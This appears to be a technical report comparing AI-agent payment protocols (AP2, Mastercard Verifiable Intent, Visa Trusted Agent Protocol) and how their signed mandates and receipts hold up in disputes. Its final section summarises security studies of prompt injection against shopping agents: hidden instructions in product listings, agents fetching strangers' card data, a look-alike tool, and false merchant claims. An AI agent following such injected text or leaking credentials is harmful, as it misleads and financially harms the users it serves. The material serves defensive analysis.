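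The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* illustrates its credential model with the sale of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The agent asks the wallet for the last four digits of the card, the card network and a credential number, and the wallet keeps the other fields hidden. The request also contains two separate objects. One has the text for the confirmation screen, with the price as "USD 150.00", and the other has the mandates, with the price as 15000 cents. A well-designed wallet would compare the two or build its screen from the mandates. Otherwise, a faulty agent could show the user one price and have her sign another.

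The models differ most in what the user can deny. If her own wallet key signed the mandate, she has to explain how that happened without her approval, and she would need some evidence that, for example, someone stole her phone or the wallet misled her. If the provider signed, she can say that she never approved anything, and only the provider's own records could contradict her.

The provider usually runs the agent too, so it may control both the key that signs the limits and the key that signs the purchase. It can't secretly loosen the limits afterwards, because the merchant and the credentials provider already have the originals. But it could have signed limits that the user never saw, and if the agent bought the wrong shoes, the provider would have the most to gain from claiming that she saw them. I would want independent evidence of her approval for any purchase large enough to dispute.

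The provider model has a practical advantage for merchants, though. An established company has vouched for the user's approval, and the merchant can pursue that company if the user never gave it.

The documentation allows a mix of the two, in which the agent's provider also issues user credentials. It also says verifiers might one day trust a user's passkey directly.

### What the receipts record

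The verifier must answer every mandate with a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the mandate. AP2 calls any such receipt a Mandate Receipt. In a purchase, the merchant signs a Checkout Receipt and its payment processor signs a Payment Receipt. A credentials provider or network that rejects a Payment Mandate must also return a Payment Receipt with the error.

| Field | Checkout Receipt | Payment Receipt |
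|---|---|---|
| `status` | Success or Error | Success or Error |
| `iss`, `iat` | Issuer and time of issue | Issuer and time of issue |
| `reference` | Hash of the closed Checkout Mandate | Hash of the closed Payment Mandate |
| `error`, `error_description` | Error code and explanation, only after a failure | Error code and explanation, only after a failure |
| Transaction number | `order_id`, only after a success | `payment_id`, always |
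| Outside confirmation | None | Numbers from the payment processor and network, only after a success |

The `reference` field links each receipt to one mandate, so a merchant can't reuse the receipt for another order. The agent also needs the receipt, because it isn't allowed to retry with the same open mandate until it has a signed rejection.

A successful Checkout Receipt shows that the merchant accepted the order, and a successful Payment Receipt shows that the payment went through. Neither has a field for a dispatch date, a tracking number or the buyer's confirmation that the goods arrived. If the merchant ships white sneakers, or an empty box, both receipts are still valid and accurate. The order number might lead to a delivery record, but that record would be on the merchant's own server. A Checkout Receipt supports only the third of the five facts that a task receipt could establish,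 namely that the performer accepted.

### Checking the records in a dispute

AP2 sets out five checks for an arbitrator. For the sneakers, they would go as follows:

1. Repeat the merchant's checks on the Checkout Mandate, including the signatures, the permitted merchant and the item.
2. Hash the merchant's signed cart afresh, and confirm that the result begins with NivWhuqf.
3. Hash the closed Checkout Mandate, and compare the result with the `reference` in the Checkout Receipt.
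4. Check that the Payment Mandate belongs to the same cart.
5. Hash the closed Payment Mandate, and compare the result with the `reference` in the Payment Receipt.

For the fourth check, the specification refers to the payment processor's rules, which require a match with the cart but don't mention the price limit. An arbitrator who followed only the listed checks would not compare 19900 with 20000. The credentials provider should have compared them before the payment, but an arbitrator should do it again because an overspent limit is one of the most likely complaints.

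In the first section, the user told her bank that she had wanted the plain white sneakers and would never have paid $199. These records are evidence against both claims, since the open Checkout Mandate lists only the gold pair and the open Payment Mandate allows $200. She can still argue that she never approved those limits. Because the agent's provider signed the open mandates, the bank would then have to look at the provider's evidence.

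The bank also has to collect the records. It may be able to get the Payment Mandate from the card network or the credentials provider, but only the merchant and the shopping agent are expected to have the Checkout Mandate. The specification suggests a future version could let the bank request it automatically, using the `transaction_id`. For now, AP2 doesn't specify how to retrieve the records or how long anyone must keep them. Whoever keeps them has to store the encoded text exactly as it arrived, or the hashes won't match.

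Expiry is also hard to check. The sneaker mandates were valid for an hour, and the dispute starts weeks later, so an arbitrator has to ask whether they were valid at the time of the purchase. The five checks don't identify a reliable source for that time. The agent sets the time in the closed mandates, and the merchant and its payment processor set the times in the receipts. If these times agree to within a few seconds, the arbitrator can be fairly confident in them. But if the agent's time falls just before the deadline and the merchant's just after it, the arbitrator can't tell from the signatures whose clock was right.

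## Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Mastercard launched Agent Pay, its program for shopping agents, in April 2025, several months before Google announced AP2. Agent Pay controls which agents can pay and where, but a payment credential doesn't show what the user asked for. On 5 March 2026, Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent, a format for signed records of the user's instructions. Verifiable Intent has a lot in common with AP2's mandates, but it gives stronger evidence of the user's approval than AP2's sneaker example does, because the user signs the limits with a key on her own device. However, it has no signed receipts and no field for delivery.

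### Registered agents and restricted tokens

Agents must be registered and verified before they can pay through Agent Pay, Electronic Payments International reported at the launch. A summary by Legal Context Protocol calls this step "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. A merchant can learn from registration whose agent is calling, but not whether the agent is following its user's instructions.

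A registered agent pays with an Agentic Token, which stands in for the card number. Mastercard (2025) built these on the tokens already used for contactless phone payments. According to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, each token belongs to one agent and is restricted to a particular session and merchant, so a thief who copied a token from one shop could not spend it at another. Eco is an outside vendor, so the actual restrictions may differ from its description. According to Legal Context Protocol, merchants can accept the tokens without new code because a one-time verification code travels in the ordinary card payment fields.

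The issuing bank keeps "visibility and control" over the tokens, in the words of Fintech News Singapore, and retailers can recognize that an agent is making the purchase. The tokens don't seem to cover every agent. Mastercard has since begun testing a score in the US that estimates for issuers how likely it is that an agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. A bank would have little need for that estimate if the payment already carried a registered agent's token, so the score is probably meant for agents that pay in other ways, such as with a saved card number.

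Mastercard also wants to give banks more context. In its example, a user approves a trip once, and her agent books flights, a hotel and transport from several merchants. To a bank, this could look like fraud on a stolen card. Evidence of her approval would help the bank let the payments through, but a token alone doesn't provide that evidence.

### Three layers of signatures

Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced Verifiable Intent in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a single record that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. The published specification instead describes a chain of up to four signed credentials that different parties receive.

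The specification is still a draft, version 0.1. Its overview, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), uses this request as an example: "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The credentials for it would be as follows:

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, such as a bank | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and network, the user's public key | About a year |
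| 2 | The user's device | Limits on the checkout and the payment, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3a | The agent | The final payment amount, the card and a transaction number | About 5 minutes |
| 3b | The agent | The final cart and its hash | About 5 minutes |

The bank issues Layer 1 once, and the user can shop with it for a year. When she wants the racket, her agent turns the request into constraints and she approves them. Her device then signs Layer 2, which includes a hash of Layer 1. Layer 2 has one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment, and the `cnf` field in each identifies the agent's key. Mastercard requires the two keys to be identical, so one agent can't fill the cart while another pays.

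Once the agent has found a racket, it signs Layers 3a and 3b with that key. A verifier who has never heard of the user or the agent can work down the chain from the bank's public key, because the bank's signature authenticates the user's key and the user's signature authenticates the agent's.

Mastercard calls this the Autonomous mode. In the Immediate mode, the user is present and approves exact values, such as three tennis balls for $5.99. Layer 2 then contains the final cart and payment but no agent key, and it lasts about 15 minutes. The agent only forwards it, and there is no Layer 3.

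The FIDO Alliance adds that the user must approve through a biometric step, such as a fingerprint. This helps show who used the key, although Mastercard leaves key management out of the specification. The strength of the biometric evidence will depend on the bank or wallet that set up the device.

A thirty-day mandate gives the agent time to wait for concert tickets to go on sale, but a thief who copied the agent's key could spend within the user's limits until the mandate expired. Even the shortest Layer 2 mandate in the Autonomous mode lasts a day, while AP2's sneaker mandates lasted an hour.

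### Eight constraints, and a racket of the wrong size

Revka, a program for running AI agents, includes a third-party version of the specification's data formats. It has eight types of constraint:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| `mandate.checkout.allowed_merchant` | Where the agent may shop |
| `mandate.checkout.line_items` | Which products it may buy, and how many |
| `payment.allowed_payee` | Who may receive the money |
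| `payment.amount` | The size of one payment |
| `payment.budget` | The total of all payments |
| `payment.recurrence` | A subscription that the merchant manages |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | Repeat purchases that the agent manages |
| `payment.reference` | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to |

In this format, the payment mandate for the tennis order might look like this:

```json
{
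  "vct": "mandate.payment.open",
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
  "payment_instrument": {"type": "card", "id": "card-1"},
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount", "currency": "USD", "max": 29999},
    {"type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the checkout mandate"}
  ]
}
```

Revka's code stores every amount, including the budget, as a whole number of cents, which avoids AP2's confusion over 100.50 and 1000.00. It also has a rule for comparing merchants, which AP2 lacks. If both records have a merchant identifier, the identifiers must match; otherwise, both the name and the website must match.

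The agent still has to interpret the request. It can easily convert "under $300" into 29999 cents, but "some balls" is harder to convert because a line item needs a quantity and a list of acceptable products. The agent has to propose a quantity, and the user has to notice if it is unreasonable, such as 200.

Only some of what she approves is enforceable. Mastercard separates limits that software can test, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which are informational. Fourez's announcement mentions an agent that buys "a specific item in the right size". If the shop has a separate product code for each size, the line items can enforce the size. If one code covers every size, a racket with the wrong grip size passes all the tests. A task such as translation would depend even more on such descriptions.

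Developers can add constraints, and *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a group of them for conditions outside the transaction. In one example, an agent has a valid mandate to buy shares, but the exchange has halted trading. Neither the user nor the agent can vouch that the exchange is open, so an outside party must sign a fresh statement that it is, and the verifier checks that statement before the other limits. A verifier that doesn't recognize the new constraint must reject the mandate, as in AP2. The draft comes from two individuals and has no standing as an internet standard, but the idea would be useful for task receipts. A manufacturer could require a signed statement from an outside reviewer before its agent paid a translator.

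### What each party sees

The merchant receives Layer 3b, with the cart, and the parts of Layer 2 that limit the checkout. The payment network receives Layer 3a and the payment limits. As in AP2, this keeps the $300 limit from the merchant and the choice of racket from the network.

What the issuing bank sees is less clear. Mastercard's overview says the network receives the payment half but doesn't specify what the network passes on. The FIDO Alliance describes an issuer that receives only what it needs to check for fraud. If the issuer is also the credential provider, it knows the user's key and card from Layer 1, but that layer contains nothing about any particular purchase.

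The cart's hash links the two halves, as in AP2, and someone handling a dispute would need both. Fourez promises "a clear audit trail" that all parties can use to resolve disputes quickly and fairly. But Mastercard lists dispute resolution as out of scope for the specification, which leaves open who must keep the two halves and who can demand them. Under the privacy design, no party routinely holds the whole record, which makes this gap more serious.

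### Field by field against AP2

| | AP2 version 0.2 | Verifiable Intent version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the limits | The agent's provider or the user | The user |
| Credential for the user's key | Only if the user signs | Layer 1 |
| The agent's key | `cnf` in each open mandate | `cnf` in each Layer 2 mandate |
| Final cart | `checkout_jwt` and `checkout_hash` | The same two fields, in Layer 3b |
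| Link from payment to cart | `transaction_id` | `transaction_id`, in Layer 3a |
| The request in plain language | None | `prompt_summary`, optional |
| Verifier's signed answer | Checkout Receipt and Payment Receipt | None |
| Delivery | None | None |

The most important difference between AP2 and Verifiable Intent is whether the user must sign herself. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign for her, which makes it easier to deny that she approved, while Verifiable Intent always requires a signature from her own device.

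The `prompt_summary` field in Revka's code partly restores something AP2 dropped after version 0.1. If the summary said "a racket for a ten-year-old" and the agent bought an adult one, an arbitrator would have evidence of the mistake even if the purchase met every constraint. The field is optional, so the user can't count on it.

The field names suggest that a mandate written for Verifiable Intent may fail in AP2, and vice versa, although Fourez describes the two as "aligned". AP2's verifiers must match the mandate type exactly and reject constraints they don't recognize. AP2's sneaker mandate has the type `mandate.payment.open.1` and limits the price with `payment.amount_range`, while Revka's code from June 2026 uses `mandate.payment.open` and `payment.amount`. If that code still matches Mastercard's specification, a strict AP2 verifier would reject the tennis mandate. A converter couldn't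 rename the fields afterwards without breaking the user's signature, so her software has to know which format the merchant accepts before she signs. Two companies exchanging task receipts would likewise have to agree on field names before anyone signed.

Neither format records delivery. Revka's code has an object called `Fulfillment`, but the verifier builds it from the item, merchant and amount in Layer 3 and checks those values against the user's limits. The object would be the same if the shop sent a cracked racket. The merchant's cart could include a promised delivery date, since AP2's *Checkout Mandate* leaves the cart's contents to other specifications, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. The date would be evidence only of what the merchant promised.

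*Quantifying Trust* (2026) treats both formats as authorization only and proposes a separate settlement layer on top. The buyer's fee stays in escrow until the performer signs a record of what it delivered and an evaluator checks the result against agreed criteria. The record can include a hash of the output. In the translation dispute, this layer would supply the performer's signature on the German file, a signature that Verifiable Intent lacks.

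### Live use and endorsements by October 2026

In March 2026, Fourez promised to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay's programming interfaces "in the coming months". The best evidence of progress is a live purchase reported in The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, in which an agent bought a coffee according to instructions the consumer had recorded in advance. The payment ran on Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent, and Antom, Ant International's merchant payments business, supported its acceptance. The account comes from the companies involved. It shows that the parts can work together, but a single undisputed purchase is little evidence of how the records would hold up when a customer complains.

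Agent Pay itself has been rolled out further. According to Eco, Citi and US Bank piloted it in September 2025, and it became available to all US cardholders that November. But nobody appears to have published an independent count of Agent Pay purchases, with or without Verifiable Intent.

The other evidence of adoption is weaker:

- **Endorsements.** Adyen, Checkout.com, Getnet, IBM and Worldpay praised the framework in Mastercard's announcement. Fiserv said it was integrating with Agent Pay. Worldpay wrote in *Agentic commerce needs trust layer no one owns* that AP2 and Verifiable Intent "sketch" a verifiable mandate, which is a fair description of two drafts.
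- **Plans.** The Paypers' *Lobster.cash and Mastercard team up on AI agent payments* describes a planned service for cardholders who use the OpenClaw agent. Basis Theory, another endorser, is to supply the layer that handles the payment credentials.
- **Code.** ZeroClaw, another program for running agents, added its own version of the format 15 days after the announcement. Its developers reported that 44 tests passed. They also had to replace a "hallucinated" web address for the specification, so a language model may have written part of the code. Revka's data types closely match ZeroClaw's, and the two may share an origin.

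Mastercard has also moved into business purchases. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported the June launch of Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between agents. A company using the service issues credentials to its agents and sets what they may buy and how much they may spend. Mastercard enforces the limits at payment, and the merchant can identify the company behind the agent. Antom completed a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services. The Paypers' account connects Verifiable Intent with the coffee purchase but not with this pilot.

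Agent Pay for Machines comes closest to the translation example, where the company needed proof that the manufacturer's agent had authority to order. Its controls could establish that the agent was allowed to spend €1,600 on translation, but not that it was allowed to approve safety text, because approving a finished translation isn't a payment.

Independent researchers have said little about Verifiable Intent so far. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines AP2 and three other protocols, but not this one. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes Verifiable Intent as proof after the fact, which supports dispute resolution rather than prevention. That seems too narrow, since a network that checks a purchase against the limits before paying can stop an agent from overspending. The description does fit purchases within the limits, where an agent can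 still choose badly. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, similarly argues that the cardholder's authorization doesn't make the agent trustworthy, and reports that Mastercard acknowledges this in its own specification. The point is sound, although Pico was promoting a product to fill that gap.

It is also uncertain whether other networks will adopt Mastercard's format, which the FIDO Alliance has not finished reviewing. EMVCo, a technical standards body for card payments, has drafted a shared layer called "Intent Services", where authorized companies could register a user's instructions and look them up later. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need with a grocery budget of $300 a month, which, like AP2's budget constraint, requires a running total of spending. A shared register could keep that total, but it would also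 put more of the user's shopping history in one place.

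## Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

AP2 and Verifiable Intent add records for the parties to sign. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead has the agent sign the web page request it already sends. Visa (2025) developed the protocol with Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and blocks unwanted bots, and announced it on 14 October 2025. The signature lets a merchant recognize an agent that Visa has approved, but it doesn't show what the user told the agent.

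Merchants' defences against bots can also block honest shopping agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchant sites with two automated visitors that openly identified themselves as bots. Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%), and the share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The visitors gave a name rather than a Visa signature, so the study doesn't show whether a signature would have got them in.

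### One signed request

Browsers and agents fetch pages by sending HTTP requests. A site usually recognizes a bot by its network address and by the name in the request's `User-Agent` header, a name anyone can copy. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard, lets the sender sign chosen parts of a request. Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using these signatures to identify bots. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the latest draft of those rules.

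Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, print a sample request for Visa's protocol. Adapted to the gold sneakers, with the long values shortened, it looks like this:

```http
GET /sneakers/gold-w9 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
  created=1735689600; expires=1735693200;
  keyid="poqkLGiy"; alg="Ed25519";
  nonce="e8N7S2MF"; tag="agent-browser-auth"
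Signature: sig2=:jdq0SqOw:
```

| Field | Meaning | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The site's name | Reuse of the signature at another shop |
| `@path` | The page | Reuse on another page of the same shop |
| `created`, `expires` | The period of validity, here one hour | Use of an old copy |
| `nonce` | A random value for one use only | A second use within the hour |
| `keyid` | The key that the verifier should look up | A check against the wrong key |
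| `tag` | Whether the agent is browsing or paying | Confusion between a visit and a purchase |

To sign the request, the agent writes the site's name, the page and the signature settings in a fixed format called the signature base, and signs that text with its private key. The merchant's system rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key.

Most merchants won't write this software themselves. Cloudflare can run the checks for them. It first checks that both signature lines are present. It then finds the public key that matches `keyid`, confirms that the current time falls within the hour, and looks in its cache for an earlier use of the `nonce`. Next it checks the tag, which must be `agent-browser-auth` for browsing or `agent-payer-auth` for paying. Finally, it rebuilds the signature base and verifies the signature.

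The one-time value matters most for a purchase. Without it, someone who copied a signed request could send it again within the hour, and the shop might treat the copy as a second order. Visa's rule is stricter than Web Bot Auth, which doesn't require a one-time value and recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours.

Visa's tags also cause a compatibility problem. Meunier and Major's draft requires the tag `web-bot-auth` and a `Signature-Agent` line with the web address where the agent publishes its keys. Lohe and Allen's sample uses `web-bot-auth`, which would fail their own checks, and has no `Signature-Agent` line. A merchant that built its verifier from the latest draft alone could therefore reject a shopping agent that follows Visa's rules. An agent could probably avoid this by attaching two signatures, since HTTP Message Signatures allows several on one request.

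### The directory of approved agents

RFC 9421 assumes that the verifier already has the signer's public key, as the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures Directory* (2025) points out. A shop can't collect keys in advance from every agent that might visit. In Web Bot Auth, each agent publishes its keys at its own web address. The shop can then recognize an agent it has dealt with before. But a dishonest developer can also publish a key, and can move to a new address if shops block the old one.

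Visa adds an approval step in which developers register their agents with Visa, which hosts a directory of the agents' public keys. A merchant that finds a key there knows that Visa has approved the agent that uses it. AP2's first version left open who should vouch for keys, and Visa can fill that role because merchants already deal with it. Mastercard hosts a separate directory for Agent Pay, which uses the same kind of signature, so a developer who wants both networks to recognize an agent has to register it twice.

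### Separate signatures for the shopper and the payment

A merchant may also want to know whether the agent's user is an existing customer and how she will pay. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide to its sample code, lists the details an agent may pass on with her consent, such as an email address, phone number or loyalty number. The list also includes the Payment Account Reference, which lets a merchant recognize a card it has on file without seeing the card number.

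In the guide, the agent sends these details as query parameters, the text after the question mark in a web address. The signature in the sample request covers `@path`, which excludes that text, so someone handling the request in transit could change the email address without invalidating the signature. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent instead puts the shopper's details and the payment data in two objects in the request body and signs each separately. These signatures fix the problem as long as the merchant can also tell that the objects belong to this request and not an earlier one. Mastercard, whose Agent Pay has a similar payment object, tells merchants to check that the object's one-time value matches.

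The agent signs both objects with the same private key that it uses for the request. All three signatures therefore come from the agent, not the user, and they are still valid if the agent attaches the wrong customer's email address. An identity token from an outside company could confirm who the user is, but it wouldn't show that she wanted sneakers.

### What the merchant can prove afterwards

If the merchant keeps the signed request for the gold sneakers and the user later complains, an arbitrator can rebuild the signature base, check the signature and ask Visa whose key it was. This would show that an approved agent asked this shop for this page, and that its software dated the request to midnight UTC on 1 January 2025. As with a JWT, the signer sets the time, so the merchant needs another source, such as Cloudflare's log, to confirm when the request arrived.

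Three practical gaps weaken this evidence:

- **The order itself.** An agent usually places an order by sending data in the body of a request, and the signature in the sample doesn't cover the body. The merchant could prove that the agent opened the checkout page but not that it ordered one pair rather than two. The agent can close this gap by adding a `Content-Digest` line with a hash of the body and signing that line too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most bots only read pages, and hashing would force them to hold each body in memory before sending it.
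- **Old keys.** Agents replace their keys from time to time and remove the old ones from their directories. A merchant that expects a dispute next year should save the public key along with the request, and Visa would have to keep a history of which agent had which key.
- **Logs.** If Cloudflare checks the signature and the merchant records only "verified", the merchant is back to relying on an entry in its own log. To give an arbitrator something to check, it has to store the signature and the lines that it covers.

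Visa's guide to the protocol tells merchants that the signature lets them verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". Web Bot Auth, on which the protocol is based, explicitly rejects that reading. It says that a valid signature shows that someone with the published key signed the message, and that the site must decide whether the request is authorized. Neither Visa's approval of the agent nor registration with Mastercard settles that question. The `agent-payer-auth` tag doesn't settle it either, because it is the agent's own statement that it has come to pay.

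### How Visa records the user's instructions

Visa records the user's request in a different system, Visa Intelligent Commerce, which is its platform for agents that pay with Visa cards. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can set spending limits and merchant categories in advance, or ask the agent to check with them before it pays.

The user first adds her card and sets up a passkey, a signing key that her phone unlocks with a fingerprint or screen lock. When she asks for sneakers, she confirms her identity and her agent files the instruction with Visa. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), from Visa's payment-processing subsidiary, gives the format. For the gold sneakers, the central part might look like this:

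```json
{
  "mandates": [{
    "mandateId": "d48ac10b",
    "declineThreshold": {"amount": "200.00", "currencyCode": "USD"},
    "effectiveUntilTime": "1777345957",
    "quantity": "1",
    "description": "Gold sneakers, women's size 9"
  }],
  "consumerPrompt": "Find me some gold sneakers for under $200"
}
```

The limit, expiry time and description are compulsory, while the quantity, the merchant's name and the user's own words (`consumerPrompt`) are optional. Visa's record therefore always has a plain-language description, which AP2 dropped in version 0.2, but the agent writes that description. In Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, the sample prompt is "Authorize payment to Best Buy", but the merchant name field is empty and the limit is $10,000. If Visa's software checked only the structured fields, that agent could spend the money at any shop.

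Visa calls this entry a mandate, but the format has no field for the user's signature on it. Another part of the request records how and when she confirmed her identity and can include the response from her passkey. Cybersource's request to start the identity check contains the merchant and the total amount, but not the description or the prompt. The passkey response is good evidence that she approved something at that moment, and perhaps that she approved $200, but probably not that she had read the word "gold".

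Visa then makes two comparisons. When the agent asks for payment credentials, it has to name the merchant and the amount, and Visa checks them against the instruction. When the merchant requests the money through its bank, Visa checks that request against what the agent named. If the agent asks for $199 and the merchant tries to charge $249, the second comparison should stop the payment. Visa's overview says that comparison depends on matching the merchant identifier from the agent with the one from the bank, and lists a mechanism for this among the things still needed.

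Neither comparison reliably detects the wrong shoes. When the agent asks for credentials, it may send product names and the shop's refund policy, but those fields are optional, and a program can't always tell whether a product fits a description.

Visa and the agent's developer keep the record. Visa has the developer encrypt the instruction before sending it, and Cybersource returns an instruction number that the developer must save. The agent's side makes every call in Cybersource's guide, from enrolling the card to confirming the purchase, and none of those calls gives the merchant the instruction. After a purchase, Cybersource sends the agent a signed payload. The guide shows only a placeholder for this payload, so it's unclear whether a merchant could use it to prove anything.

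The merchant therefore can't verify the user's instruction independently. It knows that the payment went through and can infer that Visa found it within the limits. In a dispute, it would depend on Visa to have stored the instruction correctly and to produce it. That may be enough for card payments, where the merchant and the user's bank already rely on Visa to run the network. The agent can also change the limit later, and in Cybersource's sample the instruction number stays the same, so an arbitrator would need to know which version applied, a problem that AP2 avoids by using hashes.

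### Deployments, mostly as counted by Visa

Visa has offered the protocol publicly since October 2025, according to its *Release Notes* (2025). Twelve companies, including Microsoft, Shopify, Stripe and Worldpay, gave it early feedback, though they don't necessarily use it. Digital Transactions reports that the payment processor Nuvei supports the protocol. Lohe and Allen wrote that Cloudflare would let merchants admit all registered agents with a single rule, and that American Express would also build on Web Bot Auth.

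Intelligent Commerce has more reported activity but few firm numbers. The available figures, which appear to come from Visa, are more than 30 partners building in its test environment, more than 20 agent platforms connecting directly, and "hundreds" of completed purchases. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes a pilot of a later product with seven partners, including Amazon's cloud business AWS. This product also accepts other networks' cards, and Visa expected to offer it more widely during 2026.

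Hundreds of purchases is a tiny number for a card network, and some may have been tests. Nobody appears to have published how many merchants check the signatures, how many signed requests they receive or how many agents are in Visa's directory. The availability of passkeys will also limit growth, because Intelligent Commerce normally requires one before a user can give an instruction. Biometric Update's *Visa expands payment passkeys from issuer rollout to AI agent commerce* reports that Visa has only recently launched them in India, with one bank.

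### Signed requests for work other than purchases

A company could add signed requests to its agents' traffic with fairly little work. A2A messages can already travel over HTTP, so the manufacturer's purchasing agent could sign the request carrying its order for the German manual without changing the order's contents. The translation company could have a service like Cloudflare check the signature before the order reached its own software.

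The agent would have to sign a hash of the request body, because the body contains the order. If the order also included the manual's digest, the signature would support the first of the five facts for a task receipt, namely what the requester asked for. RFC 9421 also covers signing responses, and a response's signature can cover parts of the request. The translation company could therefore sign an acceptance linked to that order, and later sign a message containing the digest of the German file.

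None of these signatures would show that the purchasing agent had authority to order or approve safety text. According to *PCM* (2026), a general agent protocol called ANP also has agents sign their requests under RFC 9421, and its specification states that authentication alone doesn't imply business authority. Visa can partly make up for the missing proof of authority because it holds the user's instruction and can refuse a payment that exceeds it. The two companies have no such intermediary, so the purchasing agent would still need a credential from the manufacturer. It could send that credential in a header covered by its request signature, which would tie the authority to one order.

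## Attacks and mistakes that leave the signatures valid

Prompt injection is hostile text that redirects a language model. A shopping agent reads product descriptions, reviews and messages from strangers, and its model may follow an instruction hidden in them as if the user had given it. AP2 assumes nobody can prevent this. It treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker and relies on constraints to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

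Signed mandates protect well against theft, because an open mandate works only with the agent key and a closed one works only for its own cart. But a hijacked agent may still be able to get its own purchases signed. AP2 lists the merchant's signature on the offer and the mandate's constraints as safeguards against an agent picking a bad product. The signature doesn't help if the merchant wrote the text that hijacked the agent. According to AP2, the constraints should still keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

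Constraints can cap the money lost, if somebody has set them. Three kinds of failure are still possible: the agent chooses badly within its limits, the mandate misstates what the user wanted, or the agent uses a valid mandate twice. Version 0.2 has a rule against using a mandate twice and can limit the cost of a bad choice, but it can't detect a mandate that misstates what the user wanted.

### Four studies, mostly of demonstration programs

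At least four security studies of AP2 appeared between January and September 2026. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January, after attacking a shopping program they had built themselves. A month later, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay published *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, in which they simulated the reuse of mandates. After version 0.2 of AP2 came out, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to it in *Beyond the Mandate* and rated eight of them high. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* then retested the attacks from *Whispers of Wealth* on version 0.2 and added a new one.

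| Study | AP2 version | What the researchers tested | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debi and colleagues | 0.1 | Their own program, with the user present | 30 trials |
| Lan and colleagues | Before 0.2 | Their own verifier, with simulated requests | 5,000 in the test with a stated count |
| Aviv and colleagues | 0.2 | Their own test system | Five demonstrations, with no success rates |
| *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* | 0.2.0 | Google's sample code, unmodified, with the user present | 50 scenarios for each of two attacks; 90 in the benchmark for the third |

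Aviv and colleagues built their own system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. The September study uses version 0.1's names for the mandates, although the code is from version 0.2.0.

One attack in these studies happens before any mandate exists. The shopping agent looks up the user's cards in a wallet, and hostile text can make it look up somebody else's. In Debi and colleagues' program, a dishonest user obtained another person's data in 2 of 10 trials, and the program partly attempted to fetch such data in 3 more. In the September retest, the attacker was a merchant, and the agent looked up the wrong person's cards in 90% of the scenarios. That agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that the sample uses by default, and everyone in its wallet was fictional.

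Constraints can't stop this attack because no mandate exists yet. But AP2 already requires the credentials provider to verify that an agent may access a card, so a wallet that reveals strangers' cards violates the protocol. The flaw is therefore more in the sample programs than in the protocol. An ordinary access check would prevent the leak. The researchers propose a stricter fix, in which the agent never handles the user's account name and receives a single-use token for one cart and one merchant.

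Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a related problem on a shared platform. A camera shop's competitor ran a tool with nearly the same name as the official one, and some of the shopping agent's requests went to it. The competitor learned the identifiers of live transactions and used them to send instructions to the credentials provider. The signatures on these instructions were valid but identified only the platform, so an arbitrator could not have traced the instructions to the competitor.

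### A bad choice within the limits

Debi and colleagues gave their program the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. All four of its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 10 ordinary trials, the program never put an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, that product came first in all 10 trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences.

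With only ten trials, even a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The study also measured only which product the program ranked first, and the user still had to approve the purchase. The researchers proposed filters to detect hostile instructions and independent checks before the agent uses sensitive tools, but they tested neither.

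A filter of that kind would probably miss the new attack in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, because the attack contains no instruction, only a merchant's false claim about a product. Suppose a user asks for running shoes under $200. A shop has a suitable pair for $120 and another for $190, but it falsely states in the description of the $190 pair that the $120 pair has been discontinued. The agent relies on this claim and buys the $190 pair. The constraints have worked as designed, since the shop is on the user's list, the cart matches the listing, and the price is below the limit, but the user has paid $70 more than she needed to.

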